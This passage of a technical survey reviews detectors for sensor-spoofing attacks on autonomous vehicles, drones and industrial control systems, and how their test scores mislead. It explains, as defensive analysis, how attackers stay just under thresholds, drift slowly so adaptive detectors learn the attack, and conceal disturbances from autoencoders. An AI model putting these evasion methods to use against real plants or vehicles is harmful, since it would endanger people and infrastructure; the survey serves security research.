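AVMON also detected attacks better than SAVIOR. On the drone, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%, while SAVIOR needed a rate above 30% to detect as many. When Abdo and colleagues falsified the GPS position of a ground vehicle, SAVIOR detected only biases above 5 m. AVMON also detected biases below 1 m, though it must have some lower limit, since its predictions are off by 16 cm on average in the closed-loop test.

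AVMON raised the alarm 0.6 seconds earlier than SAVIOR on average. Without its change detector, the lead was 0.3 seconds, so about half of the advantage came from better predictions. In separate drone missions with attacks on the GPS, accelerometers and gyroscopes, the average delay before the alarm was 0.2 seconds. The drone's open-source autopilot, PX4, runs its innermost control loop about 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the drone would act on false motion readings about 80 times before the alarm.

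PID-Piper instead uses an LSTM to predict the output of the drone's controller, such as a motor command, and compares the prediction with the actual output. In tests by Abdo and colleagues, 85.0% of PID-Piper's predictions on sharply curving routes fell within the preset detection threshold, compared with 97.7% of AVMON's. On gentle routes, 96.4% of PID-Piper's predictions and 99.0% of AVMON's did. They suspect that PID-Piper accumulates errors because it predicts without feedback. This comparison covers only prediction accuracy, so it does not show how many attacks PID-Piper would miss.

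AVMON's developers produced these results on routes they chose. Their attacks overwrote values directly, which is cleaner than real radio or acoustic interference. It is still hard to attribute the size of the gap on curved routes to these choices, because the gap appears where the EKF's straight-line approximation is weakest.

### How accuracy limits the attacker

A detector's threshold must be higher than the errors that occur in normal driving, or it will keep raising false alarms. Based on the closed-loop results, a detector that used only the tuned filter and a simple limit on position error would need a threshold of about 6.5 m. An attacker could then shift the reported position undetected by roughly that much at any moment, which is more than the width of a lane. With the neural network, the threshold could fall to about half a metre, and a car that far off course may still be in its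 lane.

An attacker can add a bias slightly larger than the threshold without being detected. The residual contains both the attacker's bias and the model's own error, which partly cancel when they have opposite signs. An accurate model also reduces this extra margin.

None of this stops the slow drag described earlier. Abdo and colleagues tested attacks that always stayed just under the threshold and found that AVMON allowed smaller deviations than SAVIOR. But they acknowledge that a tighter threshold only makes the attack take longer. They hope the delay will be long enough for an independent check, such as an occasional position fix from roadside equipment, to reveal the drift.

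Because the learned correction takes sensor readings as input, a falsified reading can also change the error the network predicts, which might hide part of an attack. The correction may also be less accurate in conditions missing from the training recordings.

### Learning normal motion without equations

A detector can also work without equations of motion. In *A Unified Anomaly Detection Methodology for Lane-Following of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer as a one-class detector on 32,115 samples of normal driving by the Apollo software in a simulator. The model uses forward and sideways acceleration, rate of turn, and heading.

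They used the GPS spoofing method described earlier, which exploits moments when the satellite position outweighs the other sensors. Their detector identified malicious GPS input in 0.07 seconds, or about six messages at the simulator's rate of 85 per second. They report an average improvement of 9.7% over other one-class methods on this task.

The four quantities describe how the car moves, and GPS spoofing changes them because the car reacts to a false position. In the recordings, a spoofed car moved differently from one making a normal turn or lane change. The method is convenient because it needs no model of the GPS receiver. But an attacker who shifts the false position gently enough that the car responds with an ordinary steering correction would leave much less evidence of the attack.

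### Does the object have a past?

A vehicle's equations of motion don't describe what else is on the road, so a LiDAR scan containing a false car can be consistent with every position and speed the vehicle reports. To flag the scan as abnormal, the model would need to have learned what all possible streets look like. Most detectors for this problem run narrower checks on the suspicious object.

One way to detect a false object is to check whether it has a plausible history. A real car approaches over many scans, while points that an attacker injects may appear suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) was the first paper to use the motion of objects in this way for LiDAR. Its system, 3D-TC2, predicts where objects should be in the next scan and compares this with the bounding boxes that perception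 software draws around the objects it recognises. 3D-TC2 therefore depends on that software, which sometimes draws a poor box or misses a small object.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works with the raw points instead. It takes the last ten scans, which cover one second, and estimates how each point moved from one scan to the next. It then shifts the old points to where they should be now and overlays them on the new scan. Next, it groups neighbouring points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters appear only in the new scan, and if enough is left of them, the method raises an alarm.

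Estimating the movement is the hard part, because real points can be wrongly matched to injected ones. If a false car appears next to a real one, an algorithm that matches each point to its nearest neighbour may treat part of the real car as having moved into the false one. Cho and colleagues therefore penalise solutions in which points from the same cluster move differently. Their method represents the movement with a small neural network, which it fits afresh to each pair of scans. Because the network is never trained on a collection of normal drives, the method does not rely on new streets resembling earlier ones.

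They tested ADoPT on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and added simulated objects to individual scans. "Dense" attacks used up to 200 points and fooled object detectors in 96–97% of cases. "Sparse" attacks used up to 64 points and succeeded less than 21% of the time. Cho and colleagues also ran two earlier methods on the same data, including 3D-TC2 with two different object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. All figures are percentages of scans:

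| Result | ADoPT | 3D-TC2, PointPillars | 3D-TC2, SECOND | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense false car detected | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 48.0 |
| Dense false cyclist detected | 98.3 | 95.0 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| Dense false pedestrian detected | 95.2 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| False alarms in the dense test | 4.5 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 47.2 |
| Sparse false car detected | 85.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 54.4 |
| False alarms in the sparse test | 9.3 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 47.9 |

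3D-TC2 detects large false cars as well as ADoPT does, but its results for cyclists fall from 95% to 46% when the object detector changes. ADoPT does not depend on the object detector and does far better on pedestrians.

ADoPT is still some way from being usable in a car. At ten scans a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds on average. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to process a scan on a server with a graphics card, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 29 m in that time. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy. Cho and colleagues used the attack results to choose the clustering settings. They chose different settings for dense and sparse attacks, although nobody would know in advance which kind a car would face.

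The false objects in this test also lasted for only one scan. An attacker who makes a false object appear in successive scans gives it a history, and the ghost-vehicle attack that Zhang and colleagues consider most feasible requires this. Cho and colleagues propose deleting suspicious points as soon as the method finds them, so that they never enter the history. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds, about 21 more scans would arrive before the first deletion.

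A related check uses camera footage to verify what an object is. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which compares an object's path with the class that the perception software has assigned to it. For example, a sticker may cause the software to label a car as a person, but the object still moves like a car. PercepGuard also takes into account the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera. On real and simulated recordings, it detected 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, even when the attackers took the defence into account.

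### Does the object obey the geometry of the scene?

A single scan can also contain evidence that a car is fake. Laser pulses do not pass through a real car, so no pulses return from a region behind it, called its LiDAR shadow. If the sensor is 2 m above the road and a car 1.5 m tall stands 10 m away, the lowest pulse that clears the roof reaches the ground 40 m from the sensor. The scan should therefore contain no reflections from the 30 m of road behind the car. If it does, the "car" may consist only of injected points.

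The same reasoning can help detect an object that an attacker has erased. If the attacker removes a car's reflections, the road behind the car is still missing from the scan, leaving a shadow with no object to cast it. To fill that gap, the attacker would also have to forge reflections from the road.

Shadow-Catcher, a method from 2021, checks such shadow regions. CARLO, from 2020, similarly checks the free and hidden space around each bounding box. Another method compares the number of points on an object with its distance, because a real car returns fewer points the farther away it is. All three apply fixed physical rules to objects that a learned detector has found.

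A correct physical rule can still fail if the perception software supplies inaccurate boxes. In Cho and colleagues' tests, CARLO detected 48% of the dense false cars with a false-alarm rate of 47%, which is barely better than chance. It did only slightly better against sparse attacks, which it was designed to stop. Cho and colleagues blame boxes that fit an object loosely or surround nothing, since any error in the box also misplaces the expected empty space. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and the result concerns CARLO, not shadow checks in general.

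### Do the other sensors agree?

A third approach compares sensors that respond to different physical signals. For distance sensors this can be very simple. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, place several sensors in a row and let them measure the distance to the same object. The method applies to ultrasonic sensors, radar and LiDAR alike. If sensor 1 measures s₁ and is a metres to the side of sensor 2, which faces the object directly, sensor 2 should measure

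ŝ₂ = √(s₁² − a²).

With s₁ = 10.05 m and a = 1 m, the expected distance is 10.00 m. The detector, which has no learned component, adds up the differences between expected and measured distances and separately checks for sudden changes over time.

In a simulation without attacks, the total difference averaged 0.13 m, and a threshold of 0.27 m gave a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Simulated attacks replaced one reading with 0.1 m, as if an obstacle had appeared at the bumper, or with 100 m, as if the object had vanished. Both produced obvious peaks in the total difference, as expected from errors of 10 m and 90 m. The simulation gives no detection rates for subtler attacks and leaves out the vehicle's motion.

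*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check nearly all the other sensors. It picks out distinctive points in each image, such as the corners of windows, and works out their positions in space from successive images. It then uses the car's reported movement to predict where these points should appear in the next image. If the GPS reports a sideways movement but the camera's view does not shift, the predicted points no longer match the actual ones.

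The same comparison can expose a false obstacle. Suppose a sensor reports an obstacle 10 m ahead, at a point 200 pixels from the centre of the camera image. If the obstacle is real, the point should move outwards by about 22 pixels when the car drives forward 1 m. If the point actually belongs to a kerb 50 m away, it will move by only about 4 pixels, which shows that there is nothing at the reported distance.

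PhyScout detects a hidden obstacle when the perception software stops reporting an object but the points that belonged to it are still where they should be. It also flags a sudden change of label, such as when a car becomes a "bird" although its points have not changed. PhyScout uses geometry and fixed thresholds throughout, with no learned model of normal driving.

Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout in the CARLA simulator with the Apollo driving software, writing false positions and obstacles directly into Apollo's messages. In one test, they moved the reported position sideways by 0.2 m per image for ten images, and PhyScout's error measure rose to 132, above the threshold of 40. PhyScout detected all five kinds of attack they tried, with delays of 55 to 75 milliseconds. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn false perception data into a control command, so the alarm could arrive before the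 car acted.

Xu and colleagues also tested PhyScout on a small ground robot with a real camera. The robot drove indoors at 1 m/s towards a printed stop sign, which in some runs carried a pattern designed to hide it from the perception software. PhyScout detected the attack every time, in 76 to 81 milliseconds, and raised no false alarms when the sign was unaltered. However, the test was small and used only one kind of attack, and a corridor with a single sign offers few opportunities for false alarms. The simulation results are optimistic too, because the researchers set the thresholds after observing both normal and attacked runs.

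Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the camera alone makes it a single point of failure. They exclude very dim light and heavy fog, and assume an attacker cannot alter large parts of the image.

### Checking LiDAR against motion sensors

Some vehicles also use LiDAR to find their own position. They match each scan to earlier ones and calculate how far the vehicle has moved, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). An attacker who injects points into a scan can cause a false match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 m in real-world experiments on three common SLAM algorithms, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

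That attack worked poorly in places with many distinctive features, where the algorithm has plenty of genuine points to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcome this in *D-SLAMSpoof* by changing the injected pattern over time, and report much higher success rates in cities and indoors. Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR position with one calculated from the vehicle's own motion sensors (dead reckoning). They report that it detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting error.

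Lasers have no effect on an accelerometer, so the comparison makes sense, but dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² adds 2.5 m to the position after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it. The comparison is therefore most useful against sudden errors. An attacker who adds a small error over several minutes could keep it within the uncertainty of the motion sensors.

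### LiDAR attacks at driving speed

Most of the detection results above come from simulators, altered recordings or slow machines, but attacks have now been tested in conditions closer to real traffic. Early LiDAR attacks on moving vehicles were carried out at around walking pace, because it is hard to keep a laser pointed at a passing sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracks the LiDAR and aims the laser automatically, so that they could test attacks at high speed and long distance (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, also covers detection.

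At higher speeds, a car covers more ground during any detection delay, and the scene changes more between scans, which makes it harder to tell a false object from a real one that has just come into view. A detector that works at 1 m/s may therefore do worse on a motorway. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) included real driving in their tests of a camera-based method that checks whether an object's properties and behaviour are consistent with physical rules and the rest of the scene.

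*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors redirect the LiDAR's own pulses so that objects seem to be somewhere else. A reflected object can persist from scan to scan and move smoothly as the car approaches, so checking its history may not expose it. The paper proposes software detectors and a thermal camera, which might show that nothing is warm where the LiDAR reports a vehicle. Its experiments used one family of LiDARs at low speed in dry weather, and the proposed defences have not yet run on a complete self-driving system.

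## Do good test scores carry over to operation?

Operators choosing a detector usually have little to go on except a published F1 score, which is a poor guide to how many alarms they will get in daily use and how many of those will be real. Researchers compute the score on a recording with known attacks, often with a generous scoring rule and a threshold tuned on the same attacks. In daily use, attacks are extremely rare, nobody labels them, and the plant or vehicle keeps changing.

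### Point adjustment

The F1 score treats every second of a recording separately. If an attack lasts an hour, a detector has to flag nearly all 3,600 seconds for a near-perfect score, although one alarm would be enough to send someone to the tank. A scoring rule called point adjustment tries to correct for this by counting every second of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one. False alarms outside the attack still count as false alarms.

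The rule became a standard step in testing anomaly detectors, and some papers reported no other score, according to Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Its flaw shows up with a "detector" that ignores the sensors altogether. Take a recording of 10,000 seconds that contains one attack of 500 seconds, and raise an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds. On average, 5 alarms fall inside the attack and 95 outside it:

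| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked seconds counted as detected | 5 | 500 |
| False alarms | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 5% | 84% |
| Detection rate | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

If each second triggers an alarm with probability q, random alarms hit an attack of L seconds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^L.

This probability is 99.3% in the example, but only 45% for a one-minute attack. Attacks in the usual test recordings last between 100 and 5,000 readings, as Kim and colleagues point out, so random alarms nearly always receive the extra credit.

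The same happens on real recordings. In the comparison by Sarfraz and colleagues, point adjustment raised the F1 score of random alarms on SWaT from 0.218 to 0.963, higher than any real detector they tested. Random alarms also came first on WADI, with 0.783. MERLIN, a method that searches a recording for its most unusual stretches, scored 0.934 on SWaT with the adjustment and 0.217 without it. An alarm that never stopped would also score about 0.22 on SWaT, because roughly 12% of the readings belong to attacks.

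The adjustment also inflates the scores of detectors with some skill. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* gives a worked example from 2022 in which the adjustment raises the detection rate from 20% to 79% and the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85. The adjustment also ignores delay, so an alarm in the last second of an attack counts as much as one in the first.

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter version, PA%K, which gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random alarms in the example would get no extra credit, since they cover about 1% of the attack. When one warning per attack is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which calculates the detection rate over whole attacks but precision over single moments. The random alarms would then have a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 5%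 and a score of 0.10.

Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports point-adjusted scores alongside the plain F1 score and PA%K, and acknowledges that point adjustment can overstate performance. Readers therefore need to check which scoring rule each paper uses before comparing results.

### Tuning on the test

Researchers can also inflate a score by choosing the threshold after looking at the attack labels. Suppose the highest anomaly score in a week of normal training data is 5. In the test recording, normal readings score as high as 6, and three attacks reach 4, 7 and 9. An operator who sets the threshold just above 5 detects two attacks and gets some false alarms. A researcher who knows the labels can set it at 6.5 and report two detected attacks and no false alarms with the same detector.

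Sarfraz and colleagues followed this practice only to match earlier papers. Because they were not satisfied with it, they also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate for every possible threshold. This area gives a better idea of how a detector would perform with a threshold not fitted to the attacks.

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) notes that detectors trained only on normal data have settings to tune besides the threshold, and that some of these detectors may need attack samples for this. Other detectors hardly depend on their settings and even work across different plants, which makes them the safer choice for an operator who has never recorded an attack.

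How researchers divide a recording can also make a test easier. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT to see how hidden attack data in the training set affects them. For ten of the detectors, they pooled the readings and divided them into training, threshold-setting and test sets without keeping the time order. A test reading may therefore come from the second after a training reading. This split suits a comparison in which only the training data changes, but a detector in operation cannot train on normal readings from the hours it will monitor. For the eleventh detector, an LSTM autoencoder, they kept the time order and set the threshold on the first half of the attack recording.

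### What the test recordings leave out

The broadest review of these practices is *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023), which covers 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed detectors for industrial systems, 130 of them from 2021 alone. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, and 509 used only one, although the review found 35 public datasets. They measured success with 186 different metrics and variants, and 157 papers gave no quantitative measure. On average, a paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, when shared datasets and metrics would have allowed at least six comparisons.

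At least a fifth of the papers that reported a detection rate did not report how well the detector recognised normal data. A detector that raised an alarm every second would have a perfect detection rate, even though it would never recognise normal data.

SWaT and a small gas pipeline testbed appeared in 20.4% of the papers, more than all other public datasets, and they have opposite weaknesses. Researchers carried out each SWaT attack only once, so a missed attack might be bad luck or a sign that the detector misses all attacks of that kind. The gas pipeline recording contains repeats of 35 attacks, sometimes with slight variations. Shuffling it before splitting it into training and test sets puts examples of the same attacks in both, so a supervised detector's high score does not show whether it would recognise a new attack.

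SWaT's attacks also differ greatly in length, and a single one accounts for 63% of all attacked readings. Lamberts and colleagues ran five detectors on SWaT. One of them, a neural network, caught most of the other attacks but missed this one, and had by far the lowest detection rate. There is no obvious reason why the longest attack should be the most dangerous.

Their experiment also showed how much the ranking depends on the metric. A detector that flags violations of logical rules derived from normal data came first on many metrics. But when the researchers plotted its alarms over time, they found so many short false ones that they judged it the least usable of the five detectors. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate, because 88% of the readings are normal. On affiliation F1, a newer metric that gives credit for alarms close to an attack, random alarms scored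 higher than two of the five detectors.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the metrics that were meant to replace point adjustment. He compared several kinds of meaningless anomaly scores, such as random numbers and random walks, with the best of six real detectors on 250 recordings. A meaningless score "succeeded" if it reached 90% of the best real result. The table shows how often that happened when he took one attempt, and when he kept only the best of 10 or 41 attempts:

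| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A model is unlikely to do well on any of these metrics by luck in a single attempt, but the risk grows when researchers train it many times from different random starting points and publish the best run. AUROC is vulnerable because each recording contains only one anomaly. A score that wanders at random will sometimes be high during that anomaly, and with enough attempts, one will produce an excellent AUROC. High precision is harder to get by luck, since the anomaly makes up only about 0.3% of a typical recording and the random score is usually high elsewhere too.

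These recordings have a single channel and most do not come from industrial plants, so the percentages would differ for SWaT. Lyu recommends reporting single runs, or at least stating the number of attempts, and preferring metrics based on precision and recall.

### When attacks are rare

Even a sound test uses a recording that contains many attacks. In SWaT, for example, 12% of the seconds are attacked. On such a recording, a detector that makes one decision per second, catches 80% of attacked seconds and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99%.

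In daily use, the same detector raises about 86 false alarms a day, or 31,500 a year. If one ten-minute attack occurs in that year, the detector adds 480 correct alarms, which make up only 1.5% of the year's total. Catching every second of the attack would raise this share to just 1.9%, so a better detection rate hardly helps. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0015%, or little more than one a day.

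If the 86 false alarms come from three pump starts, software can merge them into three incidents, so operators don't have to investigate each second separately. Three incidents a day are manageable, but they add up to about 1,100 a year, against one attack. After that many false alarms, staff may check the next one less carefully.

Another option is to notify operators only if several alarms occur close together, for example three within ten seconds. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them from 86 a day to roughly one a year. The attack in the example would still meet the condition after about four seconds. Real false alarms are rarely independent, though. A pump start that the model wrongly flags for 20 seconds produces 20 alarms in a row, which also meets the condition. The rule therefore removes isolated errors caused by noise, but not the errors that arise when the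 model handles a normal event poorly. It also misses attacks that trigger only one or two alarms.

Lamberts and colleagues suggest F0.1, a version of the F1 score that gives precision much more weight than the detection rate. This brings a test closer to what operators need, but precision still depends on the share of attacks in the test recording. The expected number of false incidents per day or month would be easier to interpret, and estimating it requires only normal data.

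Vehicles have the same problem on a larger scale. One false alarm per 100 hours of driving may not bother a car's owner, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 100 false alarms a day. If each one made the car brake hard, the detector could cause more accidents than the attacks would.

### When normal operation changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the false-alarm rate stays at the value measured in the test. In practice, pumps wear, filters clog, and sensors slowly lose their calibration. Water demand changes with the seasons, and engineers install new equipment or change the control settings. A car is driven on new roads, with heavier loads and in different weather. Each of these changes can cause a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

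A small shift can have a large effect because thresholds usually lie far out in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the threshold is three standard deviations, or ±6 mm. Then 0.27% of normal readings trigger an alarm, which is about 230 a day at one reading per second. If wear increases the standard deviation to 3 mm, the threshold is only two standard deviations away, and 4.6% of normal readings trigger an alarm, or about 3,900 a day. If the standard deviation stays at 2 mm but the mean shifts by 2 mm, 2.3% trigger an alarm, or about 2,000 a day.

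A shift in the other direction causes no false alarms, so operators may not notice it. If a quieter season halves the spread to 1 mm, the threshold could be lowered to 3 mm. Until it is, an attacker can still alter readings by up to 6 mm without raising an alarm.

Moriano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In the first, new readings appear, such as higher flows in a hot summer, but the meaning of the readings stays the same. A model may flag them only because its training data included none like them. In the second, the meaning of a reading changes. For example, if two pumps used to take turns, readings that showed both running indicated a fault or an attack, but after an upgrade both may run during normal operation. More data from before the upgrade would not help a model with the second kind of change, because the model would learn the old meaning from it.

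#### A shift within eleven days

The SWaT recording provides a striking example, even though it lasts only eleven days. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined the residuals of five published detectors. For each detector, they combined the residuals of all sensors into one score, which takes into account how much each residual normally varies and which residuals normally vary together. For a single sensor with residual r, normal average μ and normal standard deviation σ, the score would be

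e = ½ ((r − μ) / σ)².

They then set a threshold that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded. If nothing had changed, about 1% of the normal readings in the later test period should have exceeded it too. For four of the detectors, including GDN and TranAD, between 78% and 80% did. A detector with that threshold would signal an alarm for about 19 hours a day without any attack.

The fifth detector, GeCo, flagged only 1.3% of the normal test readings. GeCo builds a model of the process from recordings of normal operation. Whatever had changed evidently affected its residuals much less, so the size of a shift depends partly on the detector.

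Shi and colleagues could not determine the physical cause of the shift. Eleven days is too short for seasonal changes or much wear. The operators may have run the plant differently, or the attacks themselves may have caused the shift. As Lamberts and colleagues note, SWaT can take some time to settle after an attack, and the readings from that period may already be labelled normal. The shift could also help explain why Inoue and colleagues' one-class SVM did so badly on this recording when they scaled the test data by the training data.

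This failure does not show up in the AUROC. GDN still had an AUROC of 0.81 on SWaT in the same analysis, because AUROC compares attacked readings with normal readings from the same period. If the scores of both rise together, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold from the training period becomes useless.

#### Vehicles

For machines that move, the route alone can change a detector's accuracy. In Abdo and colleagues' drone tests, SAVIOR made about six times as many inaccurate predictions on fast routes with sharp turns as on gentle ones.

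A routine update to a car's perception software could also weaken an attack detector, even if the attack detector itself is unchanged. 3D-TC2 caught far fewer false cyclists when used with a different object detector.

Weather changes the sensor data directly. Raindrops and road spray reflect some of a LiDAR's pulses, so points appear that were not in the previous scan. ADoPT looks for clusters of such points. Spray behind a lorry could trigger it if the cluster is dense enough, especially if the threshold was chosen using data from dry roads. Camera images lose contrast in fog and at dusk, so PhyScout has fewer distinctive points to follow.

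### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate, which means keeping the model and choosing a new threshold from recent normal data. In the worn-pump example, raising the threshold from 6 mm to 9 mm would bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.27%. But this also makes the detector less sensitive, so an attacker can falsify the reading by about 50% more without triggering an alarm.

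A better threshold helps only if attacks still score higher than normal readings. GDN's AUROC of 0.81 on SWaT means that one could help there. On WADI, its AUROC was 0.45 in the test by Shi and colleagues. Normal readings scored higher than attacked ones more often than not, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

A more thorough remedy is to update the description of normal residuals, which consists of their averages, their spreads and the relations between them. Shi and colleagues did this every hour, using a window of 12 hours that ended an hour before the update. They paused the updates while the detector was raising unusually many alarms, so that it would be less likely to learn from an attack. The model that produced the residuals stayed the same. The table shows the AUROC for some of their 15 combinations of detector and recording:

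| Recording | Detector | Original description | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | GDN | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| WADI | TranAD | 0.583 | 0.787 |
| WADI | NSIBF | 0.886 | 0.823 |
| SWaT | FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| SWaT | GDN | 0.814 | 0.802 |
| SWaT | TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 |
| SWaT | GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 |

The updates made GDN and TranAD perform much better on WADI but made GeCo perform much worse on SWaT, where its original description was still valid. Updating in every case raised the average AUROC over all 15 combinations only from 0.751 to 0.759.

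Shi and colleagues did much better with a simple check, which compared the typical score e in the test period with the value expected if nothing had changed. The ratio was 0.18 for GeCo on SWaT and 62.5 for NSIBF, another neural detector. Because e uses squared residuals, a ratio of 62.5 means that NSIBF's residuals were roughly eight times as large as expected. They recommended an update only if the ratio was above 10. Updates helped four of the seven combinations above that limit and none of the eight below it. Updating only those seven gave an average AUROC of 0.809.

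The check needs no attack labels, so it is attractive for real plants. However, it used the whole test recording, including hours a live detector would not have seen yet. A long attack can also raise the ratio, so a high value does not prove the plant has changed for harmless reasons. When Shi and colleagues tried the same limits on recordings of an industrial process that runs in short batches, updates helped in only 5 of the 17 cases where the check recommended them.

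Retraining the model does not always help either. When Shi and colleagues adapted GDN using only normal data, its prediction error on normal readings fell by 27.3%. But its average precision, a measure close to the area under the precision–recall curve, either rose from 0.573 to 0.593 or fell to 0.452, depending on how they fitted the description of normal residuals. One possible reason for the fall is that a model that predicts normal readings better may also predict falsified ones better.

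Retraining also takes time, because after a major change, such as a new treatment stage, operators have to record normal operation again before they can train a new model. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* describes how much training data detectors need as an open question. Until operators have enough data, they have to either run a detector that raises too many alarms or go without one.

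### Detectors that adapt by themselves

Adaptive detectors make such changes automatically. Moriano and colleagues sort them by how and when they learn. Some discard the old model and train a new one on both old and new data, which requires storing all the data. Others adjust the existing model a little with each new reading.

The timing of updates can be blind or informed. A blind detector updates on a fixed schedule, for example by always training on the last 12 hours. It reacts slowly to sudden changes and forgets older behaviour that is still normal, so a weekly filter cleaning would look abnormal every time. An informed detector updates only after a sign of change, such as a lasting rise in its anomaly scores. This avoids needless updates like the one that ruined GeCo, but an attack can produce the same sign.

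Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, list changes in normal behaviour and frequent false alarms among the main obstacles to using learned detectors in industry. They control their own detector's false-alarm rate with conformal calibration, which sets thresholds from scores on normal data, and monitor how its performance declines as the plant changes.

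#### When a detector learns the attack

Any detector that learns new behaviour can also learn an attack. In the earlier example of a tank with a pressure gauge at the bottom, a model predicts the level from the pressure. The residuals average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations. Every hour, it recalculates the average and standard deviation from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier.

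An attacker now adds 20 mm to the level reading. At first, the residual is ten standard deviations from the average, which clearly triggers the alarm. Three hours later, the window contains two hours of falsified readings. The average has risen to 3.3 mm and the standard deviation to 7.7 mm, so a residual of 20 mm is only 2.2 standard deviations from the average. The alarm stops, although the reading is still 20 mm too high.

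Pausing updates during an alarm prevents this, but a harmless change also triggers alarms, so the detector stops updating just when an update is needed. If operators override the pause, they have to be sure that the change is harmless.

Pausing the updates does not help against an attack that never triggers an alarm. If the attacker adds only 0.1 mm an hour, the average lags by about seven hours, and a typical residual is never more than about 0.8 mm above it. After twelve weeks, the reading is wrong by 200 mm. A detector that kept its original average and threshold would have raised a steady alarm within days, once the bias passed 6 mm. Predicting the level from the pressure was supposed to expose slow drift, but the updates remove that advantage.

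Shi and colleagues found that data from a long attack could enter the description of normal residuals with or without the pause, which suggests that updating is risky even when an attack isn't designed to exploit it. On SWaT, the guarded updates restored FuSAGNet's performance but not TranAD's.

No setting of the window or the pause solves this completely, because a level sensor that slowly loses its calibration would produce the same residuals as the patient attacker. To tell them apart, operators need information from outside the data, such as a maintenance record or a dipstick measurement. They can also keep the original description and limit how far the updated one may differ from it. If the limit were 10 mm, the attacker in the example would reach it after a little over four days, and someone would have to inspect the sensor before the detector could adapt further.

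## Can an attacker who knows the detector avoid an alarm?

Researchers recorded the attacks in SWaT and WADI before most of the detectors now tested on them existed, so the attacks weren't designed to evade any particular detector. A real intruder may study the detector first. In several tests, attackers who knew the detector avoided most alarms, sometimes by altering only a handful of readings. These results depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker know and control.

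### Hiding a disturbance from an autoencoder

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most detailed early tests. The attacker has already disturbed the process, for example by switching off a pump, and tries to hide the consequences by altering readings on the link between the controllers and the central monitoring computer, which runs the detector. The detector is an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its average reconstruction error over recent readings exceeds a threshold.

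The study compares three attackers. The first knows the whole detector, including its threshold, and can test alterations on it before sending them. The second knows only the general kind of detector the plant uses, so it intercepts normal readings and trains a separate autoencoder on them to make abnormal readings look normal. The third replays readings from the same time on an earlier day.

Without any concealment, the detector flagged 68% of attacked readings on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how far each attacker changed that detection rate:

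| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay | Attacker's own autoencoder | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| 70 | 55% | 31% | 7% |
| 30 | 89% | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 8% |
| 4 | 44% | 27% | 12% |
| Those on one controller | 64% | 36% | 12% |

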